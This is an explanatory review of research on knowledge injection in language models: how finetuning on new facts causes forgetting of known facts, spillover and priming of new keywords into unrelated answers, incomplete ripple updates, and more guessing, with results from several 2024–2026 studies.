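# Does teaching a language model new facts by finetuning make it misremember related ones?

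## What can go wrong when a model is taught a new fact?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large collection of writing. This first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, supplies most of what a model can tell a user about the world. After pretraining ends, companies move and new people take office. An organisation may also want the model to answer questions about documents that were never on the public web. Developers therefore try to give models new facts, either by changing the weights or by supplying text along with the question. Researchers call this knowledge injection.

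Teaching a model a new fact can damage older ones because the same weights store both. A model may learn the new fact perfectly and still do worse on others. "Misremembering" can mean at least four different faults, which can occur separately and need different tests. This section illustrates them with the invented fact that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, has moved its headquarters from Geneva to Nairobi. The real WMO is still based in Geneva.

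### How weights hold a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, in this case (WMO, headquarters, Nairobi). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) test whether a model has a triple by giving it a sentence with the subject and relation and checking whether it supplies the object, for instance "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) distinguish modifying a triple the model already has, such as changing Geneva to Nairobi, from injecting one it lacks. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) assumes in its theory that all factual knowledge fits this form, but facts in ordinary prose often involve relations too complex for a single label.

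No single cell in the network contains the triple. Each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the feed-forward part as working like a lookup table with soft matching. Patterns in the input act as keys, each matching key contributes a value, and the weighted sum of the values makes some next tokens more likely. Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), recalls facts. They recorded its internal activity on a factual sentence, then ran the sentence again with noise added to the subject's name, which tended to make the answer disappear. They then restored the original activity piece by piece to see what brought the answer back. Across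 1,000 facts, restoring a feed-forward part had the largest effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. It raised the probability of the right answer there by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Many facts have to share this machinery. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) treats recall as a signal that must be stronger than the interference from all the other facts in the same space. The paper presents this as a model that fits the data, not as a derivation.

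Whether a model "has" a fact also depends on how you ask. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original passage. The model knows the fact if it can also answer questions about it in different phrasings and in both directions, from subject to object and back. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. A wrong answer after an update is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the fact.

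### What one training step does

Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. It proceeds by gradient steps. A gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, giving how fast the log-probability of the desired token would rise if that weight rose slightly, and a step moves every weight a little way in the direction its entry indicates. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, give the effect of one such step on some other answer, to a first approximation:

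change in log-probability of the other answer ≈ η × (gradient of the other answer · gradient of the trained answer)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is zero when the two answers depend on separate weights, but when they share weights, training one moves the other up or down.

Part of this effect comes from the model's output layer and can be calculated by hand. Suppose the model initially gives Geneva a probability of 0.90 and Nairobi 0.01 as the home of the WMO. A training step on the sentence about the move pushes Nairobi's logit up in proportion to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and Geneva's down in proportion to 0.90. Suppose the model has the same two probabilities for the World Health Organization (WHO), which really is based in Geneva. Ignoring all other cities, the push on Geneva's log-probability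 for the WHO is 0.10 × (−0.90) + (−0.01) × 0.99, or about −0.10. The push on Nairobi's is 0.99 × 0.99 + (−0.90) × (−0.90), or about +1.79. In log-probability, the wrong city therefore gains much more than the right one loses, although it starts from a low level. Both pushes also scale with the learning rate and with the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two sentences, so they vanish if the representations have nothing in common.

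One step of this size has little effect, but finetuning takes many. Ren and colleagues call it "collision" when a few strongly conflicting updates make the model lose an existing answer, and "erosion" when many weakly conflicting updates gradually weaken that answer.

### Ways to supply the fact

Continued pretraining gives the model more running text, such as news reports of the move to Nairobi, and trains it to predict each next token as before. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains it on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Developers also use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and they can unintentionally teach it new facts through the examples. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT is poorly suited to teaching new knowledge, because a model needs extensive evidence to learn a fact reliably and the SFT stage is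 comparatively small.

Synthetic document finetuning teaches a model a fact by training it on generated documents that are consistent with the fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the chosen fact is true. A language model proposes kinds of documents that such a world would contain, drafts them, then criticises and revises the drafts. For each fact, the team finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They also put a marker at the start of every synthetic document, because without the marker and the web texts the model brought up the fact too often in reply to unrelated questions. A recent variant, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), also places the fact in the prompt during training. It uses 200 to 500 documents per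 fact, compared with 10,000 in the paper's ordinary version of the method.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, can do any of this training while adjusting far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W = W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the thinnest possible pair has 8,192 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. Freezing W₀ does not protect old facts, because the model uses the sum W to answer every question.

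Model editing calculates a change to the weights meant to alter only one fact or a batch of facts. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. For each question, it finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The model then has to follow that text over the "Geneva" still in its weights.

### Four ways to misremember

Suppose the update worked, and the model now answers "Nairobi" when a user asks which city the WMO has its headquarters in. It can still fail on each of these questions.

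| What goes wrong | Test question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known fact is lost | In which city is the headquarters of the Universal Postal Union? | Bern | Vienna |
| The new content intrudes | In which city is the headquarters of the WHO? | Geneva | Nairobi |
| An implied fact stays as it was | In which country is the headquarters of the WMO? | Kenya | Switzerland |
| The model guesses more readily | In which city is the headquarters of the International Fog Bureau? (There is no such body.) | I know of no such body | Oslo |

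The invented move doesn't involve the postal union, and the training text never mentions Vienna. The model has simply stopped giving an answer it used to give. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) calls this factual forgetting and shows that teaching a model new facts can cause it.

In the WHO example, the wrong answer comes from the newly taught fact. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on an odd passage in which vermilion was the colour of joy. The model then gave vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin. They call this priming. The old answer can survive priming, as when the model described polluted water as often a muddy brown before adding that it could be vermilion. Priming can also occur together with forgetting. Kaplan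 and colleagues taught models that invented places such as "Bergadena" are in Greece. If a model then puts Milan in Greece, it has both forgotten where Milan is and applied the new answer to it.

In the error about Switzerland, by contrast, the model changed too little. Cohen and colleagues use the footballer Lionel Messi as an example. A model that learns of his transfer from Paris to Miami should also update his league and his country of residence. How much else should change varies a good deal from fact to fact. A model taught that Rome is in France would also have to place the Colosseum there and change the language spoken in the city.

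A model may keep every fact it had and still become worse at declining questions it cannot answer, so an increase in guessing is easy to overlook. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) put 21,036 questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which declined 3,189 of them, or 15%. After LoRA training on one new fact it declined 758, and after training on ten it declined none. Those runs went through the same few examples ten times at a high learning rate, so gentler training might have less effect. Becker and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, though on one 4-billion-parameter model. They built three training sets with the same prompts and the same numbers of answers and refusals, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the model already knew. When asked for 500 biographies after training, the model declined 214 if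 it had already known all the claims, 13 if it had known half, and 4 if it had known none. They explain that training a model on answers it doesn't know rewards it for producing something plausible.

### How researchers measure each failure

All the tests compare the model with its own earlier state, so they need to establish clearly what it knew before finetuning. If a model answers "Bern" half the time, asking once before and once after could show a loss, a gain or no change by chance. Kaplan and colleagues therefore ask each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt, and keep only the facts that the model gets right every time or never. They train the model on the facts it never gets right and some of those it always does, and hold out the remaining known facts to measure forgetting. They also train a second model on known facts alone to see how much damage finetuning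 does without new facts. Pletenev and colleagues count how many facts move from known to unknown and how many move the other way, since gains can hide losses in overall accuracy.

Sun and colleagues measure priming by dividing the probability of the key word after training by its probability before, then averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme. As controls, they use prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries when the key word is a colour. The effect there was much weaker but still present. The ratio doesn't measure how often the model answers wrongly, since a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% gives a ratio of 100 even though no user would notice the change.

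Work on model editing has its own three standard tests, which Meng and colleagues call efficacy (whether the model learned the new statement), paraphrase (whether it gives the same fact when the wording changes) and specificity (whether an unrelated fact stays unchanged). One of their test sets pairs each edit with a single unrelated fact. This is a weak control, because an edit about the WMO that damaged the model's memory of the WHO would probably not affect its memory of who wrote some novel. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) instead choose as controls the facts whose internal representations are closest to that of the edited fact, where they expect the most damage.

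Testing whether a model has learned the implied facts requires questions that the training text does not answer directly. Cohen and colleagues use six kinds of test. For the WMO, these would include asking for the country of its headquarters, the currency used there (the Kenyan shilling), and the seat of the body that succeeded the International Meteorological Organization, which is another description of the WMO. Other questions would check whether the model also applies the edit when the question uses the abbreviation, and whether it still says that the WMO belongs to the United Nations.

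Results also depend on how answers are graded. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and asked whether a vessel made of it would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A reply that only repeats the melting rule passes their lenient grading but fails the strict one, so comparing the two scores helps distinguish reciting the fact from using it. Under lenient grading, the original model scored 4% without help and 91% with the fact in its prompt, which gives a range for interpreting a trained model's score.

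To test whether a model guesses, researchers ask it questions that have no answer. They mix in ordinary questions because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfect. Becker and colleagues found that after standard SFT their model declined only 44% of questions about made-up concepts. Some factuality scores count every refusal as fully correct, which inflates the scores of cautious models, so they also report what share of the claims are true when the model does answer.

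Most of these finetuning experiments use open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but Slocum and colleagues use one with 70 billion.

### Hallucination and ripple effect

Papers on this topic use "hallucination" in different ways. Becker and colleagues use it in a common sense, for claims that contradict real-world facts. Kaplan and colleagues use it for a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before finetuning. A mistake about an agency the model never knew about is therefore a hallucination only under the first definition. When a paper reports that finetuning "increases hallucinations", it may mean only that the model now gets some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

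Researchers use "ripple effect" in two opposite senses. Cohen and colleagues mean the other facts that ought to change once the model accepts the new one, so a good editing method makes all of those changes. Wang and colleagues mean harm to the model's memory of other facts, and write that editing methods should eliminate it completely. A model that learned that the WMO is in Nairobi but still placed it in Switzerland would fail Cohen and colleagues' standard but could pass Wang and colleagues'.

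From here on, I use "ripple effect" only in Cohen and colleagues' sense. "Spillover" is an unwanted change in facts that the new fact gives no reason to change. "Priming" is a form of spillover in which a word from the new text becomes more likely to appear in unrelated answers. "Factual forgetting" means that, after an update, the model wrongly answers a question it previously answered correctly, whether or not the fact is still stored in its weights.

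## Does learning new facts make a model get known facts wrong?

In most experiments, finetuning a model on new facts makes it get some known facts wrong. The loss ranges from almost nothing to well over half of the known facts, depending on how long the training runs and which facts the researchers test. Later work has framed the question as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Other researchers had conjectured that training a model on answers it hasn't learned teaches it to make answers up. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by varying only the share of training examples whose answers the model had not learned, then measuring how well it answered other questions.

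### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

They first had to find out what the model knew. Their questions came from Wikidata, a public database of subject-relation-object triples, and took forms such as "Where is Paris located?" The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model fresh from pretraining. Each prompt opened with four solved questions of the same kind, to show the format. For every question, the team then took these steps:

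1. They wrote ten prompts, each with a different random set of four solved questions.
2. From each prompt they took the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next token.
3. From each prompt they also drew 16 answers at random according to the model's probabilities, so that less probable answers had a chance to appear.
4. They compared all 170 answers with the correct one and put the fact in one of four categories.

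| Category | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | Some right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
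| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The scheme, called SliCK, seems to sort facts well. After finetuning on other facts, the models still got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. A fact is labelled Unknown when all 170 attempts to answer it are graded wrong, so the model may still know it. The grading is slightly too strict because it requires the exact wording of the stored answer. When the team checked 100 answers that had failed, 90 were wrong and the others were paraphrases or differed in how specific they were.

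### Slow learning and late damage

Each training set had 6,142 questions with answers, spread over 12 relations such as place of birth, capital and record label. Gekhman and colleagues varied the proportion of Unknown facts between sets. They trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the set, and by then the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training set, so the model could not have learned their answers during finetuning. If one finetuned model scored below another, the difference therefore had to come mainly from facts that PaLM 2-S already knew.

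The model learned the known examples faster than the unknown ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Up to then, models trained on the same sets with the unknown examples deleted had almost the same accuracy. With further training, the model learned the unknown examples too, and its accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the models trained without them barely declined.

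A simple formula describes the pattern:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% at the end. Both predictions are 2.4 points too low, but the predicted drop of 4.2 points matches the measured one. Because the model learns more unknown facts as training goes on, the formula alone can't separate their effect from that of long training. The comparison with the unknown examples deleted separates the two effects better.

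Overall accuracy can understate the loss on well-known facts, because a third of the test questions were Unknown from the start. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. It fell from 95.0% to 73.5% after training on WeaklyKnown facts and from 98.7% to 98.4% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone, so the loss was larger when the training facts were less familiar.

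In another run, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only some of the test questions, and its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% from the best stopping point to the end of training. It answered slightly fewer questions over time, so the share of all test questions it got right fell from about 36% to 34%. When the model had to learn the real answers, that share fell from 43% to 39%. Much of the late decline therefore seems to come from learning the new answers rather than from seeing unfamiliar questions.

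Stopping finetuning early prevents most of this damage, but only because the model hasn't yet learned most of the new facts. Early stopping therefore suits a developer who wants to teach a style of answering, but is little help to one who wants to teach the facts themselves.

### Separating new facts from finetuning

Accuracy could fall after finetuning for reasons other than new facts, such as repeated passes over a small training set. The choice of test facts also matters, because if researchers test only facts the model always got right before finetuning, any change in accuracy will be a drop.

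Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a control for both problems. They took 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations: the country of a place, the capital of a country or region, the language of a work and the work's country of origin. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first epoch or two, it picked up the question format, and its accuracy on held-out known facts reached 93%. It then learned about 95% of the new facts. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the held-out known facts fell by about 15 points, to 78.0%, and levelled off once the model had finished learning.

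The control run used the 8,000 known facts and no new ones, and ended at 95.8% accuracy. Both runs started from the same model and used the same format, learning rate and held-out questions. If the choice of facts or finetuning itself lowered accuracy, both runs should have declined, but only the one with new facts did. The control had half as many training examples, and so half as many weight updates per epoch. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because if fewer updates had only slowed the damage, the control's accuracy would have fallen gradually, and it stayed level throughout.

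The two larger models showed the same pattern. After learning new facts, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B got 85–86% of held-out known facts right, compared with 95–97% in the control. The gap is 11 or 12 points, compared with 18 for the smallest model.

These results are for facts that the models knew perfectly. The models did worse on facts they knew less securely. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43% when it learned new facts, while the control, trained only on well-known facts, ended at about 60%. On WeaklyKnown facts, the control did worse. Accuracy started at 15–17% and stayed near 14% when the model learned new facts, but dropped to 4–5% in the control. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may make barely accessible ones harder to recall. WeaklyKnown facts made up only 5% of their facts, so the result needs repeating,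 but it does mean that training only on well-known facts can also harm some of what a model knows.

### Which questions suffer most

Researchers can only estimate which real facts a model has already encountered, so Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They taught a model the details of 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining on short biographies in many different wordings, and left the other 1,000 unknown to it. They used half of the 2,000 known people in the later finetuning and kept the other half for testing.

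The team then finetuned the model on direct questions, such as "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?" In the baseline, all the questions were about known people. In each of four variants, the team switched the questions about one attribute to unknown people and left those about the other three unchanged. The table gives accuracy on test questions about the switched attribute.

| Attribute taught with unknown people | Qwen2.5-1.5B, baseline | Qwen2.5-1.5B, variant | Qwen3-8B, baseline | Qwen3-8B, variant |
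|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 20.0% | 87.0% | 15.7% |
| Death year | 60.9% | 22.5% | 86.4% | 16.5% |
| Subject studied | 54.6% | 25.5% | 86.7% | 16.7% |
| University | 46.4% | 25.2% | 70.9% | 14.9% |

The damage was mostly limited to the attribute. In the smaller model, accuracy on the other three attributes fell by less than one point on average, and accuracy on a set of real Wikidata questions fell from 19.9% to about 18%. Gekhman and colleagues had found a similar but weaker contrast, where accuracy fell by up to 14 points on relations in the training set and up to 6 on relations outside it.

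Known examples of the same attribute seem to protect what a model already knows. Dang and colleagues made between 5% and 100% of the examples for one attribute unknown, and either kept or deleted the remaining known ones. With the known examples kept, accuracy declined gradually until unknown facts dominated, but without them it dropped sharply even when there were few unknown facts. A small batch of facts that are all new and all of one kind, such as an organisation's staff list used alone, can therefore do more harm than a larger number of new facts mixed with known ones.

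"Known" here means only that the model had trained on the person's biography, which is a looser definition than SliCK's, and the smaller baseline model answered only about half of the test questions correctly. The experiment therefore shows a large fall in accuracy on facts the model had trained on, but it doesn't track whether the model's answer about each fact changed from correct to incorrect.

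The same team also taught new facts through reasoning problems, in which the model states a fact and then works something out from it. One type of problem asks for the tenth anniversary of a person's death. When the training problems of this type were about unknown people, accuracy on the same type of problem for known people fell from 67.7% to 9.1%. Accuracy on problems that used other attributes hardly changed. It fell somewhat more on direct questions, though the effect on the real Wikidata questions was very small: average accuracy across 12 variants fell from 28.6% to 27.9%, and two variants scored slightly above the baseline.

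Dang and colleagues think wording explains where the damage spreads. They rewrote the reasoning problems to change the wording, the meaning or both. After training on unknown people, performance fell by 25.6% on the original problems. On versions with similar wording, it fell by 18.8% when the meaning was the same and 16.6% when it was different. On versions with different wording, it fell by only 6.7% or 5.9%, and keeping the meaning made little difference. Most of these tests copy the phrasing of the training questions, so they may exaggerate the loss for users who phrase their questions differently.

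### From one new fact to 3,000

Pletenev and colleagues studied how the damage grows with the number of new facts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts, using LoRA with rank 1, the lowest possible. Before and after training, they asked the model their 21,036 questions with ten different prompts and recorded whether it answered each question correctly always, sometimes or never. They counted a question as improved if it moved to a higher level and as worsened if it moved to a lower one.

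| New facts taught | Questions that improved | Questions that worsened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 6.7% | 17.2% |
| 500 | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| 3,000 | 22.2% | 23.5% |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but they don't rise steadily with the number of facts taught. Teaching ten facts did more harm than teaching 3,000. With so few examples to repeat, the model began to give the same answers to many unrelated questions, and it named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. The number of different answers it gave fell by more than half. At 3,000 facts, gains nearly matched losses, but the taught facts made up 14% of the test and may account for most of the improvement.

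Before Pletenev and colleagues trained their model, it always answered 2,732 of the questions correctly. After training on one new fact, it got five of these wrong every time. After ten new facts, it got 409 (15%) wrong every time. The experiment had no run with known facts alone, so we can't tell how much of this loss the new facts caused. The training itself may have caused some of it, because adding ten well-known facts to the single new one raised the number of questions the model always got wrong from 5 to 153. Their training was harsher than that of Kaplan and colleagues, whose model trained on known facts without such a loss.

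The balance between gains and losses also depends on the model. In a smaller check with Mistral 7B, gains were larger than losses each time. With one new fact and one paraphrase of it, 15.9% of questions improved and 10.6% worsened, while in Llama the same recipe improved 2.9% and worsened 5.6%.

### Amount of training and size of model

Experiments probably disagree partly because training updates the weights more times in some than in others. In a separate test, Dang and colleagues taught the new facts by continued pretraining and changed only the batch size, the number of examples used for each update. With 16 examples per update, accuracy on the affected attribute was on average about 5 points lower than in a run with known facts only. With one example per update, which meant 16 times as many updates from the same text, it was about 37 points lower. A null result from a short training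 run may therefore be weak evidence about a longer one.

The number of updates doesn't explain everything, though. In Dang and colleagues' finetuning experiments, most of the loss occurred within one epoch, whereas PaLM 2-S still got over 95% of its HighlyKnown facts right after several epochs on only unknown facts. This may be because Dang and colleagues had taught their "known" facts only shortly before, through 50 or fewer versions of each biography. Facts that a model has seen in many contexts during pretraining may be harder to forget, which would fit the greater losses that Kaplan and colleagues found among MaybeKnown facts. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

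There is also little sign that bigger models are safer. Qwen3-8B lost more than the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the biography experiment, even though it trained for one epoch instead of three and at half the learning rate. Dang and colleagues also confirmed their main findings on Qwen2.5-32B, the largest open model in these experiments, but left models of 70 billion parameters and above to future work. The leading commercial models may behave differently, so the percentages here are not estimates for them.

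### Trivia questions and ordinary use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from closed-book questions, which ask for one short answer with no documents to consult. These questions are good for detecting a lost fact because the answer is easy to grade and the model must answer from memory. They resemble a user asking an assistant for a date or a name and getting an immediate answer. They are less like a conversation in which the model can search, reason at length or draw on a document.

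The training data are also unusual. Kaplan and colleagues made half of their examples unknown, and some of Gekhman and colleagues' training sets contained only unknown examples. Becker and colleagues checked the factual claims in 3,468 crowd-written replies from a public collection of assistant conversations and found that Qwen 3 4B already knew 79% of the claims. With only about a fifth of the claims unknown, ordinary instruction training should do less damage than the most extreme mixtures, and Kaplan and colleagues did find less damage when they trained on ordinary instructions. A company that finetunes a model specifically to teach it internal facts is closer to the extreme mixtures.

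However, the headline results may understate the loss for the facts people most need to ask about. They concern facts that the model gets right every time, and Kaplan and colleagues studied only relations where such facts are common. Obscure facts are more likely to be in the MaybeKnown group, where losses were larger.

Results for long answers are less certain. In the controlled comparison by Becker and colleagues, the evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies after training on known claims alone. That share fell to 39.5% when half the training claims were known and 39.1% when none were. On a broader set of topics, including many without a Wikipedia page, the three figures were 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%. Training on unknown claims was clearly associated with less reliable writing, but going from half unknown to all unknown made almost no difference, unlike in the formula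 of Gekhman and colleagues.

These percentages don't measure how much a model forgot, because they don't track individual facts from before training to after. The model trained on known claims also refused many requests, probably for the harder biographies, which raises the supported share of its remaining claims. It produced fewer correct claims in total, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the model whose training answers were half unknown.

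## Do new facts turn up in answers where they do not belong?

New facts can turn up in answers where they do not belong, especially when the model gave the new text's key word a very low probability before training. The most systematic evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Sun and colleagues, which also provided the earlier vermilion example.

### One odd text at a time

The team built Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts, most of them written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The texts use 12 keywords from four themes, which are colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that range from plain true facts to words in random order. In one of the false texts, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser and its needle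 points to the nearest haggis. The keyword comes at the end so that the researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to it, given the words before it.

Each odd text had its own training run. The model was already training as usual, either on instructions with answers or on Wikipedia, in batches of eight examples. For 20 to 40 steps in a row, the team replaced one of the eight examples with the text. They ran the full set of 1,320 texts in ten set-ups, using models from the PaLM 2, Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion) families.

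They then calculated the priming ratio described earlier and a matching score for memorization:

priming score = average over test prompts of [P_after(keyword | prompt) ÷ P_before(keyword | prompt)]

memorization score = P_after(keyword | its own text) ÷ P_before(keyword | its own text)

P(keyword | prompt) is the model's probability that the keyword comes next after the prompt, and "before" and "after" mean before and after training on the odd text. For vermilion, one test prompt is "The color of the sand typically is". A score of 1 means training changed nothing.

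A keyword can have a high ratio and still be very unlikely, so the team also let PaLM 2 continue the test prompts for ten tokens and counted how often the keyword appeared. It appeared more often when the priming score was higher. The new word often replaced an answer the model had previously given with high certainty. For example, the model changed the colour of sand from grey to vermilion.

### Improbable words spread most

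Sun and colleagues tested eight properties of the texts, including length, readability and how well the model predicted the text as a whole, to see which could predict priming before training. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text. When that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, training on the text caused priming, and above that level it caused very little. The pattern held in all three model families, two sizes of PaLM 2, and both kinds of training.

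Differences in priming among the 110 texts for a keyword must come from what the texts contain. All 110 share the same test prompts and starting model, so the "before" part of the priming score is the same for each. This rules out the trivial explanation that a rare word's ratio could rise a lot with little training because its probability starts low everywhere. In the earlier example of the World Meteorological Organization, the model gave Nairobi a probability of 0.01 before training. That is ten times the threshold, so a report of the move should cause little priming. If the model had given the new city a much lower probability, the risk of priming would be higher.

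Low probability may not be enough for a keyword to spread, however. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) taught fabricated facts to PaLM 8B, an older Google model, in an earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*. One was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. After training, the model also gave 79 for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. A mundane text that used the same keywords sensibly and a jumbled text with the words in random order both caused significantly less priming. Keywords in the jumbled text should be at least as hard to predict, so a text may also have to make some sense before its keywords spread. However, the comparison used only three test prompts.

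Priming is much weaker outside the keyword's own theme. When a model learned two texts with different themes at the same time, each caused as much priming as it did alone. Sun and colleagues also trained a model on 100 short false statements from CounterFact, a standard test set for model editing, and priming varied less than with the Outlandish texts. Tests that use only short statements may therefore miss the worst cases.

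### Few exposures and long memories

The link between low probability and priming can appear with fewer than 20 exposures to a text, and the exposures don't have to be consecutive. When the team put an odd text into one batch in 20, three exposures were enough. The link also held when they spaced the exposures up to 50 batches apart. A few copies of a strange claim in a large finetuning set could therefore affect answers to other questions.

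In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested how long such a claim can last. They wrote roughly 200 rewordings of each of five fabricated facts, mixed them into finetuning, then continued finetuning without them. The model's recall of the keywords dropped quickly at first, then levelled off. After as few as ten exposures, it still recalled some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. The fabricated facts also lasted longer than mundane or jumbled versions of them, which the team likens to the way people remember moderately surprising events best. They saw similar persistence in PaLM models with 128 million to 24 billion parameters and in Gemma 2B.

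The fact may last because later training changes the model's weights in a nearly unrelated direction. The team compared the weight changes from a fabricated fact with those from the finetuning task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.003, whereas it was 0.88 between two successive blocks of training on the same fact. These measurements concern recall of the fabricated fact itself, and priming might fade sooner.

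### The same text in a prompt

Sun and colleagues also gave PaLM 2 each Outlandish text in the prompt, without training on it. They introduced the text as a strange new story that the writer had learned was true, then invited the model to draw strange consequences from it before giving the test prompt about sand or polluted water. The link between improbable keywords and priming was much weaker than after training, though still visible for a few keywords such as "electrician". *What happens when LLMs learn new things?*, a blog post about the study, adds that the model memorized the texts about equally well either way. The prompt's wording encouraged odd answers, so the low level of priming is more convincing than it would be with a neutral prompt.

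### Why it happens is still unclear

Sun and colleagues write that the mechanism "still eludes us", but they tested one natural explanation, that a surprising text takes more learning. Training has to raise a keyword's log-probability by about 2.3 to bring it from a probability of 1 in 10 to near certainty, and by about 11.5 if it starts at 1 in 100,000. If a fixed share of each rise spreads to similar prompts, the less probable keyword's log-probability will rise about five times as much on those prompts.

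Priming should then increase as memorization does. Over the first five training steps, it did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The correlation between priming and memorization also differed significantly between PaLM 2 and FLAN, which has the same architecture but was further trained on instructions, so architecture alone can't explain why the models differ.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) suggests an explanation for a similar error, in which a finetuned model answers one question with facts from the answer to another. Training on an answer also raises its probability after similar questions, as in the earlier calculation about the WMO and the WHO. This would explain why priming is strongest within a theme, since prompts about colours resemble one another. It doesn't explain why there is a threshold near 1 in 1,000, or why memorization and priming rise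 together in only one of the three model families.

### Two ways to reduce priming

If improbable keywords cause priming, making the keyword easier to predict should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this by rewriting texts with "stepping stones", closely related words that lead up to the keyword. For example, one text says that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewrite first calls the banana bright red-orange, then gives vermilion as the more accurate name. They did this for the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Plain rewording, or adding consequences of the claim, reduced priming less.

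This is good evidence that the keyword's probability affects priming, but those figures may overstate how well the remedy works, because the score counts only the keyword. If the model began to describe sand as red-orange, the score for vermilion would still be good. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related words, which would help show whether the remedy also reduces priming of those words.

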